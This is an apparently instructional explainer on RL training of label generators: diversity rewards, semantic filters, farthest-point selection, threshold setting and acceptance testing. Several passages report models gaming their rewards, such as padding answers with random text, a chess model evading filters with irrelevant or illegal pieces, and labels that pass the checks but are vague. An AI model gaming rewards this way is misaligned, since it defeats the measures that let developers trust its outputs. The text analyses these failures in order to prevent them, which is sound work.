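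When the reward in DQO depended only on the final answer, the model solved the problem and then padded its responses with random text to make them differ. Chen and colleagues switched to a reward model that scores the whole response. They list the need for such a model as a limitation, because many reasoning tasks come with only a check of the final answer.

A strict length limit on labels leaves little room for padding. Labels in different languages remain a problem, since "Péage urbain" and "Congestion charge" may have different embeddings but name the same idea. Vague labels can also pass all these checks and still differ from each other. A reward that compares the resulting responses, as creative priming does, is more likely to catch them.

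Incoherence can be hard to detect from the scores. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models talk to each other for hundreds of rounds with no set topic. The conversations kept gaining new words but stayed within a narrow range of meanings. Of 13 kinds of intervention, only GRPO training with a diversity reward significantly increased the distance in meaning between separate conversations.

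When Kong and colleagues read those conversations, they found that each had broken down into repetitive and often meaningless sequences. The sequences differed from one conversation to the next, which raised the measured distance between them, but variety within a conversation did not reliably increase. The test used one small model, Qwen-7B, and one version of the reward, so it does not show that every diversity reward ends this way. Vocabulary growth was an easy-to-compute warning sign, because the total vocabulary of the trained model's conversations stopped growing early, while that of ordinary conversations kept rising.

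## Filtering labels by meaning

A diversity reward scores how different a label is from others, whereas a semantic filter accepts or rejects it. A team can place the filter at three points in training, and each placement gives the label generator a different learning signal.

| Where the filter acts | What happens to a rejected label | Signal for the label generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the responses | The response model never uses it | None from that label |
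| During the update | It already has responses and a reward, but training ignores the reward or replaces it with zero | None if training ignores it, usually a penalty if the reward becomes zero |
| Against an archive of earlier labels | It loses its reward because it matches a label from an earlier step | An idea earns reward when it is new and nothing later |

Filtering labels before the responses are generated saves the most computation, because the model doesn't generate responses for duplicates. If the filter runs during the update instead, it can use the responses too.

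### Discarding a duplicate or penalising it

Of the four traffic labels from the section on diversity rewards, the congestion charge and the levy express the same idea and earn 0.9 each, staggered school start times earn 0.6, and bus lanes earn 0.8. The table shows each label's advantage before division by the standard deviation.

| Treatment | Charge | Levy | School times | Bus lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
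| No filter | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Discard the levy before comparing | +0.13 | – | −0.17 | +0.03 |
| Compare all four, then ignore the levy | +0.10 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Give the levy a reward of 0 | +0.33 | −0.58 | +0.03 | +0.23 |
| Give both copies a reward of 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 | +0.25 | +0.45 |

If the levy is discarded or ignored, training reinforces road pricing once instead of twice. This doesn't teach the generator to stop writing duplicates, because an output with an advantage near zero contributes almost nothing to the update, as *Learn from the Gap* (2026) explains for GRPO. Giving the duplicate a reward of zero discourages it but also lowers the group's mean, so even the weakest label, school start times, becomes slightly more probable.

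A penalty can also fall on words that were fine. *TTPO* (2026) describes this problem for full reasoning traces, since a trace with a wrong answer often contains correct steps. In ordinary GRPO, the good traces in the group reinforce similar steps and offset the penalty. Similarly, when "charge" and "levy" label the same idea, rewarding the charge offsets the penalty on the levy. If both get zero, nothing in the group offsets the penalty on the idea.

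Filters based only on rewards do not compare what labels mean. *RAGEN-2* (2026) filters training data for agents by signal-to-noise ratio, which raised GRPO's average peak success on four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%. Such a filter could keep eight labels that all describe a congestion charge, as long as their rewards varied.

### StraTA

StraTA, the agent method of Xue and colleagues, filters strategies before the agent acts on them. For each training task it works as follows:

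1. The model reads the task and writes 32 candidate strategies.
2. A small embedding model turns each strategy into a vector.
3. Farthest-point selection keeps four strategies that are far apart.
4. The model attempts the task eight times under each of the four, with the strategy in view at every step.
5. Each strategy's reward is the average score of its best four attempts, minus penalties for excessive length and bad formatting, either of which can cancel out a full success.
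6. GRPO compares the four strategies with each other and, separately, compares the attempts made under the same strategy.

The reward has no term for diversity, and the update does not use the 28 rejected strategies. Selection takes a few milliseconds per task. Eight attempts under each of the four selected strategies made 32 attempts, compared with 256 if all 32 candidates had been tried.

Oversampling matters because selection can only keep ideas that the model proposes. An idea with a 5% probability appears in 19% of groups of four independent samples, but in 81% of pools of 32. An idea with a 0.1% probability appears in only 3% of pools of 32, so oversampling helps little once a generator has badly collapsed.

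Selection can also stop common ideas from becoming more common just because they already are. In the earlier analysis by Sinha and colleagues, congestion charges became more likely relative to equally good bus lanes because they appeared in more samples. If selection always leaves one label for each idea, training reinforces both equally, and the odds of congestion charges over bus lanes stay at 6 to 1.

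Xue and colleagues tested StraTA on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on the first two and an average score on the third.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.3 | 71.5 | 41.8 |
| PPO (uses a critic) | 87.4 | 68.9 | 51.4 |
| Best earlier method | 90.8 | 72.8 | 57.0 |
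| StraTA | 93.1 | 84.2 | 63.5 |

GRPO also had 32 attempts per task, so the gain over it doesn't come from extra attempts. But StraTA changes several things at once. One is self-judgment, in which the model rereads an attempt and flags actions that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task, and each flagged action loses a little reward. An ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model and smaller batches separates this from diverse selection:

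| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies alone | 79.0 | 64.0 |
| With diverse selection | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| With self-judgment | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| With both | 88.6 | 73.4 |

Diverse selection alone added 8.9 points on ALFWorld and almost nothing on WebShop. When self-judgment was already in use, diverse selection added 6.7 points on both. Varied shopping strategies may help only once the agent follows them faithfully.

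The gain did not grow steadily with the number of candidates. WebShop success was 66.7% with one candidate for every strategy kept, 56.6% with two, 69.1% with four and 73.4% with eight. The drop at two is about ten times the reported spread across seeds, which suggests that this spread understates how much training runs differ. Eight candidates still gave the best results on both benchmarks. These figures measure success, not how many different ideas the strategies contain.

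Another ablation compared ways to reward a label based on the scores of its attempts. Averaging the best half of the attempts gave 88.6% on ALFWorld, averaging all of them gave 85.0%, and using only the top tenth (in practice, the single best of eight) gave 71.0%. The score of one lucky attempt seems too noisy to measure a strategy's quality well.

### Choosing three labels from six

Farthest-point selection starts with the label closest to the average of all the embeddings. It then repeatedly adds the label whose highest similarity to any label already chosen is lowest. With Z for the set chosen so far and e for embeddings of length 1, the next label is

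$$z_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{i \notin Z}\; \max_{j \in Z}\; e_i^\top e_j$$

The similarities below are invented. "Creative" stands for the label "a creative approach", and the other five are concrete measures against traffic.

| | Charge | Levy | Tolls | Bus lanes | Night deliveries | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Levy | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
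| Tolls | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bus lanes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Night deliveries | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Creative | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The charge has the largest row total, 3.7, which makes it the label closest to the average, so it is chosen first. The label least similar to it is "a creative approach", at 0.1, so that is chosen second. Of the remaining labels, the levy's highest similarity to either chosen label is 0.9, the tolls' 0.8, the bus lanes' 0.5 and the night deliveries' 0.4. Night deliveries is chosen third because its figure is the lowest.

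The method avoided both duplicates of the charge, but it chose the vague label over bus lanes. Farthest-point selection favours outliers, and a label with no content may be far from all the labels with content. If the vague label mentions traffic, it may instead lie near the middle of the set, where the method starts its selection. Without the vague label, the same procedure picks the charge, night deliveries and bus lanes.

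The method also returns the requested number of labels no matter how poor the candidates are. If all 32 candidates described the same congestion charge, it would still return the four that differ most in wording.

### How a chess model got past its filters

The best record of what happens when a generator is trained against filters concerns chess puzzles rather than labels. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a 200-million-parameter model on puzzles from the website Lichess, then improved it by reinforcement learning. A position earned a reward of 1 if it had a single winning solution that a chess engine found only by searching deeply, 0 if it was legal but failed this test, and −2 if it was illegal.

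With a small entropy bonus and no filter, the reward rose towards 1 while the model produced one good puzzle over and over. Later it mostly produced illegal positions. A larger bonus prevented the collapse, but the model filled the board with pieces and the average reward never rose above 0.

The first filter withheld the reward from positions that the model generated with too little uncertainty, meaning that their average entropy per token fell below a threshold. Unlike an entropy bonus, it gave no extra reward for entropy above the threshold. The filter slowed the collapse but did not make training stable.

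Feng and colleagues then added a distance filter. Each new puzzle also had to differ from earlier successful ones by a minimum edit distance, roughly the number of pieces that would have to change. This gave the first stable run, but the model learned to vary pieces irrelevant to the puzzle while keeping the same tactic and solution.

The next filter compared solutions as well as boards. With all the filters and well-chosen thresholds, training stayed stable for 5,000 steps. The model also added pieces that a normal chess set does not contain, such as a second white queen, and in some runs more than 30% of its puzzles had them. Giving these boards no reward reduced the share to about 5%. After reinforcement learning, 2.5% of the model's positions met the puzzle standard, up from 0.22% before, and the positions were more varied.

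Rewording a label, like moving an irrelevant pawn in a chess puzzle, increases the measured distance without changing the underlying idea. Comparing solutions worked for puzzles because an engine can compute a puzzle's solution exactly. Labels have no such summary, and the nearest equivalent is to compare the responses they produce.

Even with the final system, the reward and the entropy began to swing in opposite directions in very long runs, as if the model were alternating between satisfying the filters and earning the reward. Feng and colleagues suggest replacing the hard entropy threshold with a softer constraint.

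### Comparing labels with an archive

The chess system stored its successful puzzles and compared each new one with a sample of 2,000 from this archive. When Feng and colleagues kept the filters but froze the model's weights, the rate of new puzzles fell towards zero. The archive therefore made training a continuing search for puzzles unlike those already found.

Rewarding only ideas that aren't already in an archive suits a project that builds a growing collection. A label generator, however, has to propose a good set every time someone asks, and a congestion charge remains a good answer to the traffic prompt however often it appeared in training. If an idea earns a reward only the first time it succeeds, the generator will move on to weaker ideas. Comparing labels only within the current group avoids this.

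When the goal is to build a collection, the archive should keep the better of two duplicates, even if it is the newer one. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a recommendation system, a language-model judge first decides whether a new entry is novel compared with its nearest neighbours. If it isn't, the judge compares it with an existing entry without knowing which is new, and the archive keeps the stronger one.

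In *Lean Refactor* (2026), a language model extracted 481,567 strategies for simplifying computer-checked proofs, and filtering them into an archive left 9,237 unique ones, or about one in 52. Other models consult the archive, but the project does not train the model that extracted the strategies.

Any filter can hide a collapse in variety, because the accepted labels look varied even if the generator now writes mostly duplicates. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), which has a language model design neural networks, counts how many candidates the filter rejects before it accepts one. If this count rises from two to 20 while a label generator is being trained, the generator's proposals are becoming less varied.

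### Setting the similarity threshold

An embedding filter treats two labels as duplicates when their similarity reaches a threshold. The team can set the threshold using pairs of labels that people have marked as the same idea or different ideas, following the annotation protocol described earlier. The pairs should cover the whole range of similarities, because randomly chosen pairs will include few of the difficult cases near the threshold.

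Suppose annotators mark 200 pairs, of which 80 share an idea and 120 do not. If errors are independent, the last column gives the chance that at least one false match causes the filter to reject a new idea in a group of eight.

| Threshold | Duplicates caught, of 80 | False matches, of 120 | New idea rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 76 | 48 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 68 | 18 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 48 | 4 | 21% |
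| 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

A threshold of 0.7 gives the best balance of precision and recall on single pairs (79% and 85%). But a new label has to pass seven comparisons, so a 15% error rate per pair would give it a 68% chance of rejection if errors were independent. In practice they will overlap, so the chance will be lower. Larger archives make the problem worse. Even with a 0.1% error rate per comparison, a filter that checks 1,000 stored labels would reject 63% of new ideas.

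If the threshold is too low, the filter treats related but different ideas, such as bus lanes and cheaper bus fares, as duplicates and keeps only ideas that are far apart. Paraphrases get through if it is too high. The right threshold also depends on what happens after a label is rejected. When the filter only discards labels from a large pool, a false match does little harm because other candidates can replace the label. When rejection brings a penalty, a false match trains the generator to avoid a good idea, so the threshold should be higher.

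Similarity thresholds don't carry over from one embedding model to another. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models to cover several perspectives on a social question, each in a short sentence. To match these sentences with human-reviewed ones, they fine-tuned an embedding model and tried thresholds from 0.65 to 0.80 on manually paraphrased examples. The best version's accuracy was 90.6% at 0.65, 94.4% at 0.70 and 87.5% at 0.80. When they changed one fine-tuning setting, accuracy at 0.65 dropped to 78.1% and the best threshold moved to about 0.80.

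They also found that words taken from the question made unrelated perspectives look alike, so their matching method replaces common words from the prompt with placeholders. For the traffic prompt, this would stop "bus lanes to cut city traffic" from resembling "tolls to cut city traffic" just because both end in the same four words.

### Opposites and the cost of a judge

Embeddings often place opposites close together. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two long sentences that differed only in the words "very well" and found a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to the way embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, since a statement and its denial appear in similar contexts. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) examines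 the same problem in general-purpose embedding models.

A filter may therefore treat the labels "make parking free" and "stop making parking free" as one idea. No similarity threshold can fix this if opposites score higher than true paraphrases. *Sentence Smith* (2025), which tests embedding models with small edits, also found that they often fail to detect the change in meaning when a word is replaced with its antonym. Replacing a word with a more general one changes the meaning more subtly, so a filter may match "give buses their own lanes" with "give some vehicles priority" and keep the vaguer label, unless it has a rule to keep the more specific one.

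A language-model judge can catch these cases, but its accuracy depends on the model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic tested judges on 100 pairs that an embedding filter had flagged as possible duplicates. The judges' agreement with human annotators ranged from 64.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 93.0% for GPT-4.1. In their separate matching test, the embedding method was more accurate than judges with up to 8 billion parameters, and it took 0.12 seconds per prompt while the judges took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds.

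In a run of StraTA's size, a judge would need about 1.2 million calls to compare every pair of candidates. Such a run has 32 candidates for each of 16 tasks at each of 150 steps, which makes 496 pairs per task at each step. Asking the judge to group all 32 candidates at once takes 2,400 calls, though it may make more mistakes on a long list.

Most archive systems use embeddings to find a few similar entries and then ask a judge. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), which generates new tasks for models, shows the judge the three nearest tasks. *Lean Refactor* shows its judge the ten nearest strategies, but skips the judge when the top similarity is 0.9 or higher, because manual checks found such pairs were almost always paraphrases. Skipping the judge would be risky for labels that can have opposites, since embeddings may also rate opposites as very similar.

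The judge doesn't always improve results enough to justify running it. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which uses language models to improve programs, rejecting candidates with a similarity above 0.95 gave a large gain over no filter, and adding a judge gave only a little more. A team can check whether the judge would help by having it review a few hundred of the embedding filter's decisions on the team's own labels.

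### A separate filter for vague labels

A duplicate filter lets vague labels such as "bring in the stakeholders" and "a data-driven plan" through because they mean different things. Lowering the similarity threshold far enough to catch such labels would merge many good ones first.

StraTA's prompt asks for a strategy concrete enough to follow strictly, but its trained agents can still write vague ones. In one randomly chosen example, the agent had to put a tissue box on a side table, and its strategy was to explore the room, find the tissue box and work out how to get it there, which restates the task. In another, the agent had to buy a mattress, and its strategy was to start with a generic search and then refine it, which would suit almost any purchase. The agent succeeded both times, so the outcome reward gave it no incentive to be more specific.

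A generality filter would judge each label by itself, before any comparison with the rest of the group. It could turn the earlier vagueness test, in which a judge considers the label as advice for five unrelated prompts, into a rule for rejection:

1. Run the test on each label.
2. Reject the label if the judge finds it sensible for four or more of the prompts.
3. Run the duplicate filter on the labels that remain.
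4. If too few are left, draw more candidates up to a fixed limit, then continue with a smaller group.

The cut-off of four is only a starting point. As with the similarity threshold, the team should set it using labels that people have already sorted. The team should also change the five prompts from time to time so that the generator can't adapt to them. The order of the filters matters too, because in the example with six labels, "bus lanes" reaches the final three only if the vague label is removed first.

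None of the studies described above tested such a filter by itself, so its benefit is still a prediction. Creative priming comes closest, since its judge scores how specific a primer is, but that score is one term in a larger reward.

GRPO compares each label's reward with the average for its group, which gives some reason to expect filtering to help. Suppose a vague label gets a reward of 0.8 and three specific labels get 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. Without a filter, the vague label has the largest advantage, at +0.075, and the best specific label has +0.025. If the filter discards the vague label, the best specific label's advantage rises to +0.05 and nothing reinforces the vague one.

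Discarding vague labels still doesn't train the generator to avoid them. If 80% of its labels are vague, a pool of 32 leaves only about six to choose from, and the team has to keep running the filter after training. Giving vague labels a lower reward than the rest of the group would make them less likely, but it could also penalise good labels that the judge wrongly marks as vague.

Rewriting vague labels instead of rejecting them would give the generator credit for words that another model wrote, though it may seem less wasteful. In *Lean Refactor*, early attempts to repair faulty strategies also frequently introduced subtler errors, so the project discarded those strategies instead.

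A generator could also learn to write uninformative labels that pass this filter. For example, "Rethink how cars, buses and bicycles share the streets" passes because it makes no sense for a bakery, but it gives the response model little guidance on what to propose. Only a test that uses the responses, such as recoverability, can detect a label like this. Running that test on a sample of the accepted labels would show how many are uninformative.

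## Running the training and judging the result

In automated AI research, a label can be a short idea for an experiment, and the response is the code that carries it out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such a label generator and rewarded each idea by running the experiment. Qwen3-30B proposed the ideas, a coding model turned each one into a change to existing software, and a cluster of GPUs ran the modified software. Training updated only Qwen3-30B.

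The training used two tasks. In the first, the ideas had to improve a GRPO program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the reward was that model's accuracy. In the second, the ideas had to improve the pretraining of a 124-million-parameter model, and the reward was 1 divided by the final loss. An idea whose code failed to run earned a reward of 0. Each task had a single prompt, with groups of 256 ideas in the first task and 128 in the second.

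The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the first task and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the second. The best reward in each round matters more than the average for research, because one breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas, but it fluctuated without a clear trend.

On the pretraining task, the model settled on two ideas. One replaces RMSNorm, a way of rescaling the network's internal values, with the similar LayerNorm. The other averages the network's weights over recent training steps. Together they made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 in the last. Both ideas are specific, so this is a case of repeated concepts. It happened even though the groups were very large.

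Both ideas are also easy to code, which probably explains much of the rise in the average. The unmodified pretraining software scores about 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched that score, raising the share that ran from 63% to 80% would produce the whole gain. Ideas were less likely to run when they followed longer reasoning, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training.

Si and colleagues tried three fixes on the mathematics task. Adding earlier ideas and their results to the prompt did not significantly improve the outcome. A reward for length stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. The third fix, a diversity reward, penalised an idea for sharing words with ideas from the previous round. Word overlap stayed level and the reward rose, but not markedly faster than without the penalty. They stopped these runs early and did not report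 how many concepts remained. A penalty on shared words would also miss a concept repeated in different words, since "average the weights over time" and "keep an EMA of the parameters" share almost no words.

A more accurate grader would not necessarily have reduced repetition. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose software improvements, using a second model to predict how well each idea would work. They compared three predictors, which ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The most common family of methods made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the ideas respectively, so the most accurate predictor led to the most repetition. During ordinary GRPO training, measures of wording changed by 2 to 8% and measures of method by 18 to 29%.

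### An illustrative run

Suppose a team is training a label generator for planning questions, such as the traffic prompt, while keeping the response model frozen. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team first sets aside 200 development prompts for regular checks and 400 others for the final test. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) describes a similar split, with a check on 150 development examples every 25 training steps and 945 final examples used only after the checkpoint was chosen. Half of the team's development prompts cover subjects absent from the training set. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, GRPO raised the average reward on the training task but slightly lowered it on other tasks.

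Before training, the team records the generator's scores as a baseline, because a similarity score means little by itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20 to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, because both answered the same prompt.

Next, the team chooses how to draw the labels. Listing them in one response gives 6.9 effective concepts out of eight, while sampling them independently gives 6.0. But the listed labels are shorter, and responses to them average 0.53 in quality, compared with 0.60 for responses to the independently sampled labels. The team therefore samples labels independently throughout the comparison.

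The table shows three training runs. "Quality" leaves out any diversity reward, so the runs are comparable.

| Run | Step | Quality | Effective concepts | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.55 |
| 1: quality reward only | 50 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 2: diversity reward added | 50 | 0.64 | 6.1 | 0.37 |
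| 2 | 100 | 0.68 | 5.9 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| 3: distance from default added | 50 | 0.63 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.67 | 6.1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.68 | 5.2 | 0.61 |

In run 1, quality improves at every check while the effective number of concepts falls from 6 to 2. Recoverability stays level because the test keeps one label per concept, and the remaining concepts still change the response. The score also excludes prompts with only one concept left, since the judge has nothing to choose between. The early-warning index from the theory of strategy collapse might have shown the problem sooner if it were recalibrated for short labels.

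To find the cause, the team draws 32 labels per prompt from the last checkpoint. The lost ideas still appear occasionally, and their responses score only slightly below those of the common ideas. The generator can therefore still propose them, but it gets no extra reward for doing so. The team returns to the untrained model and adds a diversity reward based on concept clusters, with a quality gate.

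Run 2 keeps six concepts, but recoverability falls to chance. The labels may have become vague, or the response model may not be following them. To find out which, the team gives the response model specific labels written by people, and the judge recovers those as well as before. The share of labels that recur across unrelated prompts has also risen, from 12% to 66%. The labels are therefore vague, but they still earn the diversity reward because they differ in meaning. For run 3, the team also rewards responses for their distance from the response model's usual answers, as creative priming does.

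### One remedy at a time

If the team had added both remedies at once, it would not have known which one preserved the concepts. Zou and colleagues built up their own method in stages. They first put a tag naming the method family before each idea. They then corrected the reward R of idea i:

$$\tilde R_i = R_i - \beta\, s\, \varphi(c_i)$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, β sets the strength of the correction, and φ(c) is how many standard deviations the average reward of family c lies above the average for all families. If road pricing has a φ of 1, s is 0.3 and β is 0.5, each road-pricing idea loses 0.15. The last stage exempts the best idea in each family.

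The table gives results on a benchmark of improvements to a small language model's training, with eight ideas per prompt. "Match" means at least one of the eight ideas belonged to the reference family.

| Training | Match | Distinct families | Share of largest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.3% | 3.68 | 41.5% |
| GRPO | 69.6% | 3.00 | 62.1% |
| With tags | 82.6% | 3.00 | 64.3% |
| With tags and correction | 82.6% | 3.75 | 38.8% |
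| With the exemption as well | 91.3% | 3.79 | 33.5% |

The reward correction restored the most variety, while the tags alone did not increase it. The final model has barely more families than the model trained only by imitation, shown in the first row. The match rates are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests 23 test cases, so the last step may have added only two matches.

A family's only idea in a group is automatically its best, so the exemption also covers it. If the family usually scores badly, that idea doesn't get the bonus the correction would have given it.

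### Choosing a checkpoint

Before training starts, the team should set the rule for choosing a checkpoint. In the example, the rule is to take the checkpoint with the highest quality among those that lose no more than 0.5 effective concepts and 0.05 in recoverability compared with the untrained generator. That checkpoint is step 100 of run 3. The next 50 steps raise quality by 0.01 but reduce the number of effective concepts by almost one.

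*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off on full mathematical solutions. The table shows the share of OlympiadBench problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones.

| Passes over the training data | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
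| None | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 38.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the improvement on single attempts came in the first five passes, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later, so the best checkpoint depends on how many attempts the finished system will make.

### From symptom to first change

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | First change |
|---|---|---|---|
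| Quality rises, concepts fall | Duplicates earn full reward | Lost ideas still appear among 32 labels | Diversity reward on concept clusters |
| Concepts fall and stay low | Lost ideas have become too rare to sample | Lost ideas are absent from 32 labels | Earlier checkpoint or replay |
| Concepts hold, recoverability falls | Vague labels | People's specific labels are recoverable | Reward distance from the default response |
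| Same, but people's labels also fail | Response model ignores labels | Swap in another response model | Retrain or replace the response model |
| Embedding distance rises, concepts don't | Rewording | A second judge regroups the labels | Reward clusters instead of distance |
| Variety rises, quality falls | Bad labels earn the diversity reward | Read the most distant labels | Raise the quality gate |
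| Filtered labels look varied, rejections rise | The filter hides repetition | Score the labels before filtering | Penalise duplicates |

Replay, in the second row, means training again on good outputs from earlier in the run. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) store one correct example of each type of solution and train on all the stored types equally, however often the model found each one. On one set of graph-colouring problems, this raised a small model's effective number of correct solutions from 1.04 to 1.55. Across five kinds of task, it also raised the average share of problems solved within eight attempts. The method can only preserve solutions the model has found at least once. For labels, it would also need a judge to decide which labels express the same idea.

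### Why scores on single outputs miss these failures

Scoring each label separately can't reveal repetition, because eight copies of a good label get the same average score as eight different, equally good ones. D'Aliberti and colleagues measured repetition on tasks where software can identify which solution a model has given. They compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after training with three methods on five kinds of task. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the model's correct solutions became less varied, although accuracy generally held steady or rose.

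Newer models also give accurate answers with little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight for each of 128 problems, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. Sampling more didn't solve this. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions on average, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions.

Counting distinct good ideas in a batch can also mislead. The count may rise when more labels are acceptable, even if those labels are no more varied, as in the earlier comparison of a base and a trained generator. For this reason, d'Aliberti and colleagues measure the chance that two correct outputs differ.

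Scoring outputs one at a time also fails to detect vague labels, because the response model still gives its usual good answer when a label is vague. Reading a few outputs is not a reliable substitute for measurement either. Developers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) often sampled five to ten outputs to get a sense of a model, but found it hard to work out what the outputs had in common and what was missing.

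### A different judge for evaluation

In Lee and colleagues' work, the model learned to satisfy the judge. The evaluation should therefore use a different embedding model from the one used in training, and a judge from another model family.

Using the model being trained as its own judge can make its outputs less varied. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scores from two kinds of such judge had correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 with the probability the model already gave each text. Rewarding these scores made common outputs more common at the expense of rare ones. The model can also pick up a judge's biases. In *QUBRIC* (2026), one training judge gave higher scores to longer responses, and more of the trained model's outputs then reached the length limit.

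A real improvement can persist under a different judge. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) compared two judges with a person who labelled 48 items without seeing their decisions. The judge from another model family agreed with the person at least as well as the original judge, which was more lenient. On 12 test tasks, the measured improvement was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original.

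The evaluation also needs a rule for labels that contain several ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses used a river. The effective number of metaphors was still 6.23, largely because 132 responses listed several. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. A label such as "tolls, bus lanes or night deliveries" would inflate the count in the same way, so the team should reject it or count only its first idea.

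### An acceptance test

The final test compares the trained generator with the untrained one on the 400 unused prompts:

1. Give both generators the same budget, counted in tokens for the labels and responses together. If the trained generator draws 32 candidates and filters them, the untrained one gets the same pool and filter.
2. Measure variety as the effective number of concepts in an equal number of acceptable labels.
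3. Measure informativeness by recoverability.
4. Measure usefulness by the quality of the responses, at the number of responses that users will actually receive. People should rate a sample without knowing which generator produced it.
5. Calculate the difference for each prompt, and resample whole prompts to estimate its uncertainty.

The team accepts the trained generator only if the responses are more useful and neither of the other scores falls by more than a margin chosen in advance. With invented numbers for run 3, the result might look like this:

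| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Difference (95% interval) | Interval must lie above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best of eight responses | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 0 |
| Effective concepts | 5.6 | 5.5 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) | −0.5 |
| Recoverability | 0.54 | 0.60 | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) | −0.05 |

This generator passes. The generator from run 1 would fail on variety, and the one from run 2 on recoverability.

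The result of a comparison can depend on how many attempts or ideas are counted. In the OlympiadBench results, the trained model was ten percentage points ahead with a single attempt but almost five behind with 256. When Zou and colleagues added their diversity method to an industrial system, the share of prompts with a successful idea rose from 68% to 69% counting only the top-ranked idea, and from 79% to 83% counting the top three.

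The response model should also be tested without labels, with the same token budget. If its responses are just as useful, the label generator isn't worth running.

### When variety is not wanted

Some prompts have only one right answer, and even on open prompts only certain kinds of variation are useful. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, divide prompts into eight categories according to what should vary:

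| Kind of prompt | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of a die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | A room that saves energy | The solution |
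| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as genre or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

One study tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 prompts, with five responses to each. When a general instruction asked for different responses to a question with one correct answer, the models gave about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Instructions written for such questions kept the answer the same. On mathematics problems, general instructions rarely produced different methods, while specific ones produced two or three. The judges that counted these differences agreed with people on 79% of pairs, about as often as two people agreed with each other (80%).

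A label generator trained on mixed prompts needs to identify each prompt's category before it applies a diversity reward. For a question with one correct answer, the team can switch off the reward or skip the label. For a mathematics problem, labels should name different methods, and the diversity measure should exclude the final answer. The acceptance test should report each category separately, because a gain on stories could hide new errors on factual questions.

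The intended use also affects how to judge the result. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that personalisation can call for some uniformity even in creative work. Some developers in the *Beyond One Output* interviews wanted a model's answers to vary in style or phrasing but keep the same meaning, so one idea in eight wordings could be the right result for their products.
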